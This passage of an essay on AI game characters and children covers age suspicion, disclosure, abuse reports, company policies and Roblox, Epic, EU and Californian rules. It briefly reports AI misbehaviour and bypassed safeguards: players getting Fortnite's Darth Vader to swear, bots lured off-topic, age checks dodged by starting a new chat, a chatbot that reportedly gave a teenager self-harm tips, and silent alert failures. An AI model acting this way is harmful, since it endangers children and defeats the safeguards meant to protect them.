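Ending the exchange makes sense if the character can't be made suitable for a child, like a murderer in a horror game. Otherwise it is a poor choice, because the child has done nothing wrong and will still be in the same world, on the same adult account, after Robin leaves. She will also have one fewer companion, and she may learn to sound older next time.

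A human moderator can look at the whole situation, including what other players are doing. But involving one means that someone at the company reads or hears a child's conversation, and most alerts may concern adults. At the rates in the example, a platform with a million adult accounts would send its moderators 140,000 cases. It would make more sense to handle a suspicion about age alone with an automatic message to the platform, and to call a person when there is also some sign of danger.

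Involving a parent brings in somebody who knows the child and can help her offline. The people Yu and colleagues interviewed disagreed about this more than anything else. Many parents wanted alerts about sex, drugs, bullying and disturbing characters as well as suicide, and one in effect wanted them for "even the most minor" conversation. The experts mostly wanted to reserve alerts for crises. They thought teenagers would stop confiding in a character that reported to their parents, and that some parents would overreact or not know how to help.

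The parents also tended to see danger in a single mention of self-harm, while the experts looked at whether it kept coming up. The experts counted lost trust as a harm to the child, which lowers *M* in the rule, and the parents mostly didn't. These were small groups of Americans judging text chats, and the study recruited its experts through an online panel, so it is better evidence of what people disagree about than of how many take each side. Both groups agreed that an alert should explain the context and suggest how to start a conversation, which they considered more useful than a raw transcript.

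### Who else can hear

A chatbot on a phone can tell a user privately that she seems young. But if Robin says "You sound about eight" in open voice chat, every stranger within earshot learns that a child is present. They may also learn that she is using an adult's account, and so probably has no parental controls.

Robin can reveal to other players that it suspects Mia is a child without mentioning her age. It might switch to a sing-song voice when she speaks, or tell only her "I can't talk about that with you" after discussing the topic with everyone else. Safe defaults help because Robin's behavior then changes less noticeably. When Robin needs to set a boundary, it can address the whole group by saying "No addresses in this game, please." It should use a private channel for anything specific to Mia, and a report to the platform shouldn't make a symbol appear over her avatar's head.

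Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), the instructions for its Claude apps, contain a related rule. When Claude declines something for child safety reasons, it should state the principle but not the clues it noticed. Anthropic wants to avoid teaching people how to get round the safeguard, but in a shared world the rule would also protect the child.

Asking Mia her age has problems, though it seems an obvious way to settle the matter. She would have to answer aloud, and the platform would then hold a record of a child's age, which may bring legal duties. She also has a reason to lie. Her account lists her age as nineteen, and if she thinks she'll lose the treehouse by saying "nine," she'll probably say "nineteen" too, so her answer wouldn't show whether she is an adult.

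The Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the American children's media organisation Common Sense Media, found that Claude often, but not consistently, asks users to confirm their age before discussing mental health, relationships or sex. Users can get round the check by starting a new chat. Another problem with asking in a game is that an adult looking for children would also ask "How old are you?", and friendly characters that ask it all the time would get children used to answering. Robin can take unintrusive precautions without knowing a user's age, so it doesn't need to ask. If an intrusive step depends on the user's age, the platform should check it privately.

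### A moderator with a body

*Big Buddy* (Fiani, Bretin and colleagues, 2023), a University of Glasgow study, looked at a character whose only job is protection, whereas Robin is a playmate that might have to protect someone. The researchers had 43 children aged 8 to 16 put on headsets and build towers of blocks in a virtual classroom. They told the children that their four opponents were real players from around the world, but the opponents were programmed, and each knocked over the child's tower.

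In one round nobody intervened. In the others, a large robot-like figure called Big Buddy announced a punishment aloud. It either reset the opponent's points to zero, reset them and notified the opponent's parents, or did both and threw the opponent out of the game. The University of Glasgow's *‘Big Buddy’ could help prevent virtual bullying* (2023) confirms that Big Buddy appeared to be an AI but was secretly run by a person.

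Children were sadder when nobody intervened than when the opponent received all three punishments. They felt safer when Big Buddy reset the points than when it was absent. Their anger hardly changed. The points reset made the only reliable difference in felt safety, although the paper's abstract links feeling safer to the opponent's exclusion. Harsher punishment therefore didn't clearly make the children feel safer, but they did rate all three punishments together as fairer than the reset alone. In interviews, seven thought the combination was too severe, and two children and a parent wanted a warning first.

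Seventeen parents watched a recording of what their child saw and then gave interviews. Nine found Big Buddy's presence reassuring. Eight wanted to be closely involved until they had seen that it worked, and eight wanted to hear about incidents as they happened. One suggested a report at the end of the day, because real-time alerts would be hard to keep up with. Four doubted that notifying the other child's parents would achieve much.

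This is encouraging evidence for visible help against bullying, but weaker evidence for an AI moderator, because Big Buddy never punished the wrong player. Every opponent had knocked down a tower, and the person controlling Big Buddy knew that. A real system would have to work out whether somebody had knocked down a tower on purpose or by accident, and one unfair public punishment might undo much of the reassurance. The study also doesn't show how well a character could handle a suspicion about age. Public announcements may deter bullies, but they would expose a child if they revealed her age.

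Eleven of the children wanted Big Buddy to look or sound more like a real person, and eleven others liked it as it was. Making the moderator more humanlike would make it harder to recognise as an AI.

The Glasgow group developed the idea further with experts, guardians and children in *Pikachu would electrocute people who are misbehaving* (Fiani, Bretin and colleagues, 2024). The quotation in the title casts Pikachu, the electric mouse from the Pokémon games, as the moderator, and two children in the first study had also wanted a familiar game character in that role. Fiani's doctoral thesis, *Safeguarding children from harassment in social VR* (2026), covers five studies of such moderators, including workshops with 13 children, 5 parents and 3 grandparents, and interviews with 16 experts.

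Fiani considers what a moderator should do before, during and after an incident. She argues that existing tools leave too much to the child, who has to find the block or report button while the incident is happening, and that children need help that is quick to reach and discreet. The main problem with using Big Buddy's public announcements for a suspected minor is that they are not discreet.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic do about suspected minors

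The two companies have published different rules for their own apps, starting with who may use them. OpenAI allows teenagers to use ChatGPT. Its *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) sets out four commitments for users aged 13 to 17: put their safety ahead of other goals, encourage offline relationships and support, treat them neither as small children nor as adults, and be clear about what they can expect.

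OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) describes a model that estimates whether a user is under 18 from the age on the account, how long the account has existed, when its owner is active and how usage changes over time. If the model estimates that the user is under 18, ChatGPT cuts back on gore, risky viral challenges, depictions of self-harm, extreme dieting, and sexual, romantic or violent role-play. Since August 2026, OpenAI has automatically moved these users to a separate version, which it describes in *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). According to Constantin's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), this version avoids romantic language and doesn't imply that it has feelings.

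Anthropic requires users of its Claude apps to be at least 18. If a user mentions being younger, software flags the conversation for review, and Anthropic disables the account once it confirms that the user is a minor. Anthropic also said it was developing a way to detect subtler signs, a plan Gizmodo dates to December 2025. Under the September 2026 instructions, Claude should keep a conversation "friendly, age-appropriate" and suitable for young people if it suspects that the user is a minor.

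| Situation | ChatGPT | Claude apps |
|---|---|---|
| User gives an age of 13 to 17 | Teen version | Review, then a disabled account if confirmed |
| System suspects a minor | Teen version | Suitable conversation; possible age check |
| Too little information | Under-18 version by default | Claude assumes a capable adult |
| Adult wrongly treated as a minor | Selfie check | Age verification |

OpenAI's default sets a low threshold for a precaution that imposes a fairly small burden, and the selfie check reduces that burden by letting adults get the precaution lifted. Anthropic asks for confirmation before it takes the serious step of closing an account, as the rule also recommends. But closing accounts gives teenagers a reason to hide their age, and then Claude can't adjust for it.

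Even a temporary closure can harm an adult. In *Help with age verification*, a post on a forum for blind and low-vision users of Apple devices, Seamus (2026) wrote that Anthropic had paused his account because it thought he was a child. He said the face check kept failing and he had 28 days before he would lose the account and everything in it. One post can't establish how often this happens, but letting adults verify their age only helps them if the check works for them.

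These rules don't automatically protect anyone in a game. Anthropic's *System Prompts* (2026) states that the instructions for its apps don't apply to the API, the service through which other companies build on Claude. Under Anthropic's separate guidelines for those companies, any whose products serve minors should add safeguards such as age verification, filtering and monitoring, and must tell users that they are dealing with an AI. Anthropic says it will audit these companies periodically. OpenAI offers outside developers ready-made teen safety policies. In both cases, the studio that made Robin has to put many of the protections in place itself. Mia is nine, four years younger than the youngest users OpenAI's principles cover.

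### When a child reports abuse or self-harm

If a player tells Robin that somebody is hurting her, or that she wants to hurt herself, the rule about age hardly matters, because an adult who says this needs help too. Age affects who should help and how to word the answer, but Robin shouldn't spend time deciding whether the player is nine or nineteen before it responds.

Robin should let her speak, take her seriously and say that telling somebody was a good idea. It can ask whether she is in danger now, but it shouldn't question her about the details, because its questions could suggest answers and make it harder for trained people to find out what happened. It should also stop playing its character. The people Yu and colleagues interviewed worried about entertainment characters that respond insensitively to distress, and a pirate character that answered a report of abuse in pirate talk would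 be a serious example.

Robin must not promise to keep it secret. Anthropic forbids Claude to produce anything that encourages secrecy between an adult and a child, and OpenAI's safeguards call for extra care when a teenager asks for secrecy about unsafe behaviour. Robin also should not promise too much about what happens next. Anthropic tells Claude not to give firm assurances about whether a helpline is confidential or will involve the authorities, because this varies.

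A person then has to take over, so a virtual world with many children needs trained staff who can answer within minutes. Both companies direct users to helplines, and Claude's app shows a banner when software detects talk of suicide or self-harm. These measures help less when the user is a nine-year-old in a headset, who may not be able to read the banner or see a phone. In Fortnite, a child could tell a character about abuse without anyone at Epic learning of it, unless a player reported the character.

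Whether to tell a parent depends on what the child has said. For suicidal thoughts, the parents in the interviews wanted to know at once, and one expert thought a chatbot should report them as a counsellor would. Another would first suggest a helpline after a passing remark, and tell the parents if the remarks continued. Reports of abuse are different because the person who receives the alert may be the abuser. An automatic message about Mia would go to her brother, who owns the account. Only a trained person should decide whom to contact, subject to any legal requirements.

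Systems that alert parents can fail without anyone noticing. In the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm and disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's, and no alerts arrived. The institute tried more than 4,000 prompts before and after the teen version came out and rated ChatGPT an "Unacceptable Risk" for under-18s, although it found that some protections worked, such as refusing explicit sexual role-play. An unreliable alert can be worse than none, because a parent who has switched on alerts and receives none will reasonably think that nothing is wrong.

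The replies are more reliable early in a conversation than later. In Anthropic's own tests, Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, responded appropriately to 98.6% of single messages that showed a clear risk, but in only 86% of longer conversations about suicide and self-harm. The tests used text and weren't specific to children. Mia would be more likely to mention suicide or self-harm after an hour of building than in her first sentence.

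### Trust that somebody else could use

If Robin does all this well, Mia learns that she can trust a friendly stranger who comes over, listens to her and offers to help. An adult who wants to harm her could exploit that trust.

Some of the parents interviewed similarly feared that private, intense conversations with an AI could make such exchanges feel normal, so that a child would carry the habit over to people online. One said that the AI could "warm the child up". They were talking about romantic role-play, which Robin should never engage in, and the study didn't measure whether this happens. But the worry also applies to conversations without romance if children learn from one figure how to treat the next.

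Children can also trust a protector that isn't there. Three of the children didn't realise when Big Buddy was absent. A child who thinks a protector is watching may take risks that she would otherwise avoid.

A child in trouble needs somebody she is willing to tell, so it is better to tie her trust to things an impostor can't copy or wouldn't want to than to make the helper character colder. The platform can reserve the helper's appearance so that no player can use it. It can also design the helper never to ask for a photograph, an address or a secret, and never to suggest moving to another app. A child who knows these rules can tell that any person or AI character who breaks them isn't behaving like the helper.

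Reports of abuse are an exception. A child shouldn't have to make one in front of strangers, but taking her somewhere private is what a predator would do. The platform could provide a help button that looks the same everywhere and lets her open a private channel herself. Robin could point to the button and stay where it is.

### Robin and Mia at the treehouse

When Robin walks over to Mia, it knows only that the account belongs to a nineteen-year-old. By the earlier figures, minors use 5% of such accounts. Robin already avoids beer jokes with everybody and says early on that it is a computer, so it doesn't need to change anything yet.

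Then Mia speaks, and the platform's test flags her voice, which raises the probability to 32%. Robin makes sure she understands that it's an AI by saying something like "I'm a computer talking, not a kid. Shall we do the roof?" It doesn't ask her age. When she starts to tell it the name of her school, it changes the subject by asking what her dog would think of the treehouse.

Next she mentions the tooth she lost this morning. Suppose a minor is 20 times as likely as an adult to say this, and that the remark is independent of the voice test. The test flags 45 minors for every 95 adults, and multiplying those odds by 20 gives 900 to 95, or a probability of about 90%. That is above every threshold in the table, but the situation has changed since those thresholds were set. Leaving now would probably do Mia more harm than good, because she would be alone among strangers on an adult account.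 Robin also can't contact a parent, because the only address on the account is her brother's.

Robin can still silently report to the platform that a child is probably using this account, and it keeps building as before. The platform can then limit which strangers may speak to her and ask for a new age check after the session. If the user is an adult student with a high voice who has just had a wisdom tooth out, she has lost very little so far, and the check will correct the mistake about her age.

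Later an avatar called Max joins them and asks Mia where she lives. Robin answers before she can: "We don't do addresses here, Max. Can you pass the nails?" The reply doesn't reveal Mia's age. Robin also calls a moderator, because Max's question raises *M* enough to justify the call even if Robin were much less sure that Mia is a child. Max may be another nine-year-old being friendly, so the moderator listens before taking any action against him.

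If Mia then says quietly that somebody at home hits her, Robin stops talking about the roof. It might say: "I'm glad you told me. That isn't your fault. I'm a computer and I can't fix this or keep it secret, but a person here can help. Press the blue button and you can talk to her without the others hearing." Robin should say this only if that person is really on duty. She appears as a new figure with her own name and voice and tells Mia that she is a grown-up and a real person. She decides whom to call, and no message goes to the account.

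## Platform rules and laws on AI characters and children

Robin told Mia early on that it was a computer because its makers designed it to. Whether they were required to do this depends on which platform runs the virtual world and where Mia lives.

The rules can be compared by who has to act, what triggers the duty, what the child then sees or hears, and who checks compliance. It can be hard to say who has to act, because one business may train the AI character's model, another may build the game and write the persona, and a third may run the platform. If a rule applies only to the game builder and the builder ignores it, the other two may have no duty to step in.

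### Roblox requires a notice throughout the session

Roblox gives most of the duties to game developers. Its rules for them, *Games with Generative AI*, require a notice at the start of any interaction with an AI and throughout the session, so a child who joins late can still see it. The suggested wording begins "This is an AI-powered conversation, not human," which is clearer than an icon.

The suggested notice is written, and many five-year-olds couldn't read it. Roblox Kids accounts are for children aged five to eight, according to S&P Global's *Roblox pushes lawmakers to coordinate child safety across platforms* (2026). A developer could also have the character speak the notice, but the rule requires only something visible.

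Developers also fill in a questionnaire that determines a game's age label. They must declare any feature in which a player's action, even moving an avatar, makes a generative model respond. Including an AI character doesn't by itself raise the age label. The label's accuracy depends on developers answering honestly, unless Roblox checks their answers.

How closely Roblox supervises a character depends on whose model it uses. If the developer uses Roblox's own text generator, Roblox moderates all input and output and instructs the model to keep to material suitable for all ages. A child who asks an innocent question and gets a forbidden answer isn't punished. A developer who connects another company's model is responsible for what players receive, but text must still pass through Roblox's chat service. In both cases, if a player expresses thoughts of self-harm, the character must encourage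 them to seek support.

Roblox closes some games with AI characters to everybody under 18. This happens if either of these is true:

- The game's main purpose is continuous interaction with an AI character, without a time limit.
- The game saves the context of a player's earlier interactions with the AI and loads it in a later session.

Roblox's example of the first case is a game called "Your AI friend". A building game in which players can also talk to Robin would stay open to children, even if Mia built nothing and talked to Robin all afternoon. The words "without a time limit", read literally, might also let a developer keep "Your AI friend" open to children by ending each chat after an hour. Roblox could still object, because its general description covers any game that players can use for continuous conversation with a chatbot.

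#### A quest character that remembers a name

The rule on memory is stricter, and even a small feature can trigger it. Suppose a wizard in an adventure game sends players to find three keys, and a child comes back the next day. The answers in the last column are interpretations of the rule, not decisions by Roblox.

| What the wizard says | Where the information came from | Adults only? |
|---|---|---|
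| "Welcome back, StarBuilder9." | The name on her account | No |
| "You have two of the keys." | Ordinary saved progress | Probably not |
| "I judged you worthy yesterday." | A decision the model made after talking to her | Unclear |
| "Hello, Mia. How is your dog?" | Something she told the wizard | Yes |

Roblox's own example, which matches the last row, is a game mostly about other things, with one AI character that players can talk to for only a few minutes. If that character can refer back to an earlier conversation, the whole game becomes adults-only. A developer with many young players would therefore remove the character's memory to keep them.

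The wizard's lack of memory from one day to the next should make it harder for a child to form a lasting attachment to it. But the wizard also can't detect when the same child mentions self-harm three days in a row, a pattern that the experts in the study of companion chatbots considered important. The platform could watch for repeated signs of danger without giving the character any memory of them.

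### Epic bans three kinds of design but doesn't require disclosure

Epic Games also addresses its rules to builders. Rule 1.22, which it added in April 2026, forbids them to create a persona that is designed to give medical or mental health guidance or that plays a date, romantic partner or "other intimate companion". Builders may not try to bypass Epic's safety systems, and the persona must suit the island's age rating. Epic warned builders that penalties go up to an account ban.

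These rules cover how the builder designs a character, but the character may behave in ways the builder didn't design. If a castle guard improvises advice about a child's headache, the builder hasn't created a persona designed for medical guidance, so Epic's safety layers would have to catch the remark. The ban on intimate companions doesn't rule out friendship, so Robin's persona as a playmate would probably be acceptable.

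None of Epic's content rules explicitly requires a builder to tell players that a character is AI. Rule 1.6 comes closest, since it forbids impersonating other players or pretending to be someone else in order to deceive. Rule 1.9 forbids misleading players anywhere on an island. A builder whose AI character claims to be a ten-year-old player called Josh would arguably break both rules. If the builder only gives Josh an ordinary outfit and never mentions that he is AI, a violation is much harder to identify.

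Epic Games' *Fortnite Developer Rules Change Log* (2026) lists a rule, added in November 2025, that requires developers to disclose when an item for sale gives players a meaningful advantage. The log lists no similar rule for AI characters, though it doesn't include every change. What a child sees therefore depends mainly on Epic's default display.

Rule 1.2 may do more for children, although Epic didn't write it for AI. Builders may not request or gather personal information anywhere on an island, so a builder who instructed a persona to ask for a child's surname or school would break the rule. Epic's software also clears the record of a conversation after each round, so Epic doesn't have to rely on a rule, as Roblox does, to keep builders from adding memory.

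### Europe: notices that a child can understand

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. Its first paragraph requires providers to design AI systems intended to interact directly with people so that those people are informed that they are interacting with AI. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain how the Commission interprets this requirement. They aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation.

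The provider is whoever develops an AI system, or has it developed, and offers it under their own name. The provider of Fortnite's characters is probably Epic, which supplies the models, the voices and the tool, while an island's builder writes the persona. On Roblox, the provider could be a game developer who connects an outside model and offers the character as their own. A company that supplies only a general-purpose model has no duty under Article 50, though the Commission encourages it to build in transparency. Training disclosure into the model, as Gausen and colleagues propose, is therefore voluntary in Europe.

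Notice must come by the first interaction. If children may use the system, the notice must be child-friendly, suited to their age and easy to understand. For a six-year-old, a long sentence in small print would be a poor choice. These requirements apply even if the provider intended the system for adults, as long as children are reasonably likely to use it.

The European Commission also lists methods that aren't enough alone, and several resemble the identity signals discussed earlier:

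- a general statement such as "Services on this website use AI";
- a hidden watermark;
- a distinctive tone, though it can support a spoken notice;
- a technical description such as "this system uses LLMs".

A buzzing robot voice might not count as a notice because it isn't an explicit statement. However, the Commission treats a robotic voice as one sign that it may be obvious the character is an AI, in which case no notice is necessary.

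One prominent notice is probably enough for most systems. The Commission considers periodic reminders likely to be necessary in riskier situations, such as those involving children, immersive settings or AI companions that users may become attached to. All three apply to Robin. In its guidelines, the Commission acknowledges that people stop noticing repeated banners and recommends adjusting notices to the context.

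The Commission says a provider must go further than "disclosure by design" and ensure disclosure whenever somebody asks about the system's nature, or when the conversation suggests that the person is probably misled or confused. If Mia asks "Are you a kid?" and seems to think Robin is a child, Robin should tell her that it is an AI, whether her question counts as an identity query or a role query.

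#### When an AI is "obvious" to a child

Providers don't have to disclose that a character is an AI when this is obvious to a person who is "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect". To use this exception, a provider first considers who is likely to meet the character, including people outside the target audience, and then what the average person in that group would realise. If children are likely to be present, the provider must assume less knowledge and attention. The Commission would limit the exception to cases where the average person has almost no doubt that the character is an AI.

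In one of its examples, an AI-driven NPC in a single-player game needs no notice if the game makes clear that nobody else can take part and the AI is also obvious to all users, including vulnerable ones. The second condition narrows the exception considerably, because a five-year-old may know that nobody else can join and still think there is someone inside the machine. Some of the Scottish children suspected that there was someone inside smart speakers.

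In another example, the Commission says that the exception does not cover AI in virtual reality with realistic avatars or human-sounding voices if users, particularly children, may struggle to tell it from a person. This fits Robin almost exactly. Peely, Fortnite's banana character, is a less clear case. Its body doesn't look human, but human players wear the same outfit, and the characters' voices were made using recordings of actors. Epic would have difficulty showing that children in a shared game have almost no doubt about whether Peely is an AI or a player.

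The AI Act has a less strict disclosure rule for deepfakes in fiction and art, but it makes no such exception to the duty to inform people that they are interacting with an AI. Even if a notice might spoil the story, an AI character playing a medieval gatekeeper needs one if children could mistake it for another player.

#### Mixed controllers and age checks

The guidelines also cover figures with more than one controller. They require disclosure when an AI's words reach the listener unreviewed, but not when a person who is the main party to the conversation reviews and sends them. ProxyMe, the VR prototype that rewrites what a speaker says, would seem to need disclosure if a company released it, because it outputs the altered words before the speaker can check them.

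Another part of Article 50 requires organisations that use AI to categorise people by biometric features to tell the people exposed to the system. A platform that estimates age from voices or headset movements may fall under this rule. It might then have to tell all players that it makes such estimates, though it could still choose not to disclose a suspicion about Mia.

National market surveillance authorities enforce Article 50, together with the EU's AI Office for systems under its supervision. The European Commission's summary page, *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems*, says that providers may decide for themselves what measures are adequate for interactive systems. Nobody has to test a notice with children before using it, so an authority may learn that children misunderstand it only after many have seen it.

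### California and the exception for video games

California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), in force since January 2026, covers a narrower group of systems, companion chatbots. It defines these as AI systems that give human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship across multiple interactions. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* describes this definition as slightly broader than New York's, which refers to a chatbot's ability to retain a user's history.

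It is unclear whether a character without lasting memory counts. If "multiple interactions" means several exchanges in one afternoon, Robin qualifies because it remembers what Mia said about her dog five minutes ago. If it means several visits, a Fortnite character that forgets everything after each round probably doesn't qualify.

The duties fall on the operator, the person who makes a companion chatbot platform available in California. A company whose virtual world lets players talk to companion chatbots could be an operator even if another company built them. If a reasonable person would be misled into thinking the chatbot was human, the operator must give a clear notice that it isn't. This test protects children less than the EU's does, because some characters that could fool a five-year-old wouldn't mislead an adult.

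The law exempts a chatbot that is a feature of a video game, but only if it is limited to replies about that game. The bot must also be unable to discuss mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit conduct, or to keep up a conversation on any other topic unrelated to the game.

A scripted shopkeeper meets these conditions easily. A shopkeeper that runs on a language model may not, because the exception depends on what the bot cannot do, whatever its builder intended. Players got Fortnite's Darth Vader to swear almost immediately, despite its instructions. If a child can persuade the shopkeeper to chat about her parents' divorce for ten minutes, the operator will find it hard to argue that the bot can't maintain a dialogue on other topics. Robin fails the test because it talks about Mia's dog without any persuasion.

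The exception could also discourage a helpful response. A bot that can discuss self-harm loses the exception, so an operator who wants to stay outside the law has a reason to make the character ignore any mention of it. But Roblox requires AI characters to encourage players who mention self-harm to seek support, and a child who says she wants to hurt herself shouldn't get an unrelated reply. A sensible reading of the exception would not count a fixed message directing her to help as a discussion. A court might disagree, and lawmakers could remove the doubt by saying so in the exception.

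#### What changes in July 2027

On 10 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, reports that ChatGPT had given him tips. GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) reproduces the act. It uses the same definition of a companion chatbot, so the exception for games stays, but operators that do fall under it will have many more duties to children:

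| | SB 243 | Adam's Law, from 1 July 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Whom the child protections cover | Users the operator knows are minors | Users identified as under 18, or all users |
| Notice of AI | A disclosure, then a reminder at least every three hours | A notice suited to children, repeated during long sessions |
| Time | A reminder to take a break | One hour per session and two hours per day, unless a parent changes this |
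| Memory across conversations | No limit | Off for under-16s unless a parent turns it on |
| Claims about itself | No separate rule | Reasonable measures to stop it claiming to be human, conscious or capable of emotion |
| Who can sue | A person injured by a violation | Certain public prosecutors, and a harmed child or the child's parent |

Operators must also take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from expressing romantic interest, encouraging a child to rely on it for emotional support, or claiming to understand the child because of a special relationship. The "I care" chatbot that most children preferred in the study by Kim, Xie and Yang might have to change how it talks. A character that tells Mia "I'm nine too" would arguably be claiming to be human.

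Under this act, the wizard who remembers a name could probably say "Hello, Mia" by default, because information needed to identify a user or keep a child safe doesn't count as memory. The wizard would need a parent's permission to ask about last week's conversation. On Roblox, a parent can't turn the memory on.

If there is a credible and imminent threat of self-harm, the chatbot's operator must notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's, give the child a quick connection to a crisis helpline, or do both. Lecher reports that operators will have to alert parents if a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm, but the text lets them provide the helpline connection instead. The operator should not notify the parent if doing so would put the child at risk of serious harm, which allows for the caution needed when a child reports abuse at home. If it does notify a parent, it must tell the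 child. If the operator knows that a child has seriously harmed herself because of the conversations, it must notify a parent where practicable, whichever option it chose before.

Before releasing a new or substantially changed chatbot, an operator will have to assess the risks to children and act on them. Independent auditors will check whether the operator complies. The state's Attorney General can obtain their reports, but these will stay confidential. From 2028, operators must also have tested their controls with samples of children and parents. This testing requirement applies to the design of safety features, but none of the other rules comes closer to requiring operators to find out whether children understand what they see.

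The act deletes SB 243's duties towards known minors, which may leave a gap before its new requirements start. California laws usually take effect on 1 January of the year after they are signed. If the deletion follows that rule, the three-hour reminder will end six months before the new notice becomes compulsory. Adults and children would still be entitled to the general notice when a reasonable person would be misled.

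### What counts as knowing a child's age

SB 243's child protections apply only if the operator "knows" that a user is a minor. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), a US federal law that protects the personal information of children under 13, has a similar test. It covers services directed at these children, and other services that have actual knowledge that they are collecting a child's information. COPPA regulates the handling of data, so it doesn't require Robin to tell Mia that it is an AI.

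A legal test based on whether a company knows a user's age works badly for a character like Robin. When Mia says she is nine, only a language model processes her words, so lawyers could argue about whether the company knew. Until that question is settled, a company may feel safer discarding every hint of a user's age than making a careful estimate and recording a 90% chance that she is a child.

California has partly closed this loophole. Under its Digital Age Assurance Act, an app's developer must request a signal of the user's age range from the operating system or app store. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2023* explains that a developer who receives the signal counts as knowing the age range, even if the developer deliberately ignores the signal. But if the headset is set up for Mia's nineteen-year-old brother, the signal will probably give his age range instead of hers.

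Adam's Law lets operators either determine age through this system or give every user the protections meant for children. If Robin's operator chooses the first option, it may treat Mia as an adult and still comply. The second option protects her without anyone guessing her age. It is the legal equivalent of the safe defaults in the earlier example, which had little downside, although adults may object more to a one-hour limit than to missing a joke about beer.

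#### Bills in Congress and rules on strangers

Congress has been working on broader rules. S&P Global reports that the Senate unanimously passed COPPA 2.0, an updated version of COPPA, on 5 March 2026. The same month, a House committee advanced the Kids Internet and Digital Safety Act, a package of more than a dozen bills. It includes a version of COPPA 2.0 and the Kids Online Safety Act, which would require companies to be more open about their algorithms. Neither vote created any duty for an AI character, because a bill has to pass both chambers in the same form and get the president's signature.

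Elsewhere, regulators have concentrated on contact between people. In 2026, Australia's eSafety found problems on Roblox that mainly involved adults reaching children or seeing their profiles. British ministers were considering whether to stop children using voice chat with strangers in games, according to Niche Gamer's *UK looks to ban children from using voice chat in games* (2026), though it was unclear how this would work.

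If such a ban covered only people and every platform enforced it perfectly, any unfamiliar voice a child heard in a game would belong to an AI character. In practice, some adults would get round the ban, and a child who had learned that all unfamiliar voices are AI would be more likely to trust those adults. Lawmakers who restrict voice chat would therefore need to decide at the same time how AI characters should identify themselves.

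### Three versions of Robin

The rules have different effects on three versions of Robin, all run by a company in a world that Mia shares with other players. One is a shopkeeper who sells planks, refuses to discuss anything else and forgets each customer. Another is a companion who will talk about anything and remembers Mia from day to day. The last is the Robin she met at the treehouse, who looks like another player and has no label. Here is how the rules would probably apply, if the world were on the platform or in the place named:

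| Rule | Shopkeeper | Companion | Unlabelled playmate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roblox's notice | Required | Required | Required, so its absence breaks the rule |
| Roblox's 18+ limit | Doesn't apply | Applies | Applies only if it remembers earlier sessions or talking to it is the main purpose |
| Epic's rule 1.22 | Allowed | Allowed if it isn't an intimate companion or a health adviser | Allowed, but claiming to be a player may break rule 1.6 |
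| EU AI Act | Notice required unless the AI is obvious | Notice, and probably reminders | Notice, and probably reminders |
| California, SB 243 | Probably exempt | Notice if a reasonable person would be misled; more for known minors | The same, if it counts as a companion chatbot |
| Adam's Law | Probably exempt | Child protections apply | The same, if it counts as a companion chatbot |

A child in Paris may be entitled to a notice that the shopkeeper is an AI, while a child in Los Angeles who meets the same character isn't. California's approach is reasonable if the danger is dependence, since few children will become dependent on a character that talks only about planks. It is less reasonable if the danger is confusion about who is human, because a child could mistake the shopkeeper for a human player who is good at staying in character.

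The EU's rule is the clearest for Robin, the unlabelled AI playmate. The missing label is a breach unless Robin tells the child it is an AI in some other way, such as by speaking. Under Californian law, the company could first argue that Robin isn't a companion chatbot because it has no lasting memory. On an Epic island, the builder could argue that Robin never claimed to be a person.

Mia's borrowed account matters more than any of these distinctions, because protections that depend on the company's records can fail. The company thinks she is nineteen, so she could enter an adults-only game, and the time limits and memory settings of Adam's Law might not apply. She still gets the notices that don't depend on age, which are Roblox's notice, the EU's notice and California's notice for anyone who would be misled.

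None of these rules sets a level of suspicion at which a character must change its behaviour. Adam's Law comes closest. It requires operators that admit children to have and publish a method for identifying and responding to users who are likely to be children, but a company could choose a very cautious or very relaxed threshold.

#### When another player runs the AI

Suppose instead that Robin's avatar belongs to Max, an ordinary player who has connected it to a chatbot on his own computer. He does this for fun and tells nobody.

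In Europe, Max would normally have no duty under Article 50 of the AI Act. The article's first paragraph applies to providers, and the Act excludes people who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes. The platform isn't responsible under the article either, because it only transmits sound that somebody else's AI produced. The European Commission strongly encourages such platforms to help people detect AI, but they don't have to.

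The company behind Max's chatbot does have a duty to design its product to disclose that it is an AI wherever it is reasonably likely to talk to people other than the user. But the company doesn't run the virtual world, can't put a label over the avatar, and may not know that anyone is using its product there. If Max builds the system himself from freely available components, there may be no such company. Developers of components that don't amount to a whole AI system have no duty under Article 50.

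Platform rules could fill this gap more easily than the law can. A platform could require players to switch on an AI symbol whenever software chooses their words, and suspend the accounts of players who don't. It would miss many violations, but Max would at least be breaking a rule, and another player could report him.

### Objections from the industry

S&P Global reports that Roblox supports federal preemption, under which a single national standard would replace state laws on children's online safety. Its executives argue that this is necessary in practice because children move between states. The argument has some force, since rules vary by location, as they do between Paris and Los Angeles, and a developer with three players in each of twenty states can hardly write twenty notices. But a national standard could be weaker than the best state law. A company that wants only consistency can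 already follow the strictest rule everywhere, and one notice that a child understands would satisfy most of the rules described here.

The company also warns that strict rules on one platform push children to others. Nicky Jackson Colaco, its vice president of global public policy, says that children "will find ways to platform-hop". Matt Kaufman, its chief safety officer, adds that nearly every serious incident it identifies involves a move to another platform. This is a good reason to regulate platforms together, but it is weak evidence against rules on AI characters, because Kaufman is describing people who lure children away from a monitored chat. The objection is stronger against age limits than against notices, because a child might well leave a game that removed a companion she loved but is unlikely to leave because a shopkeeper is labelled as AI.

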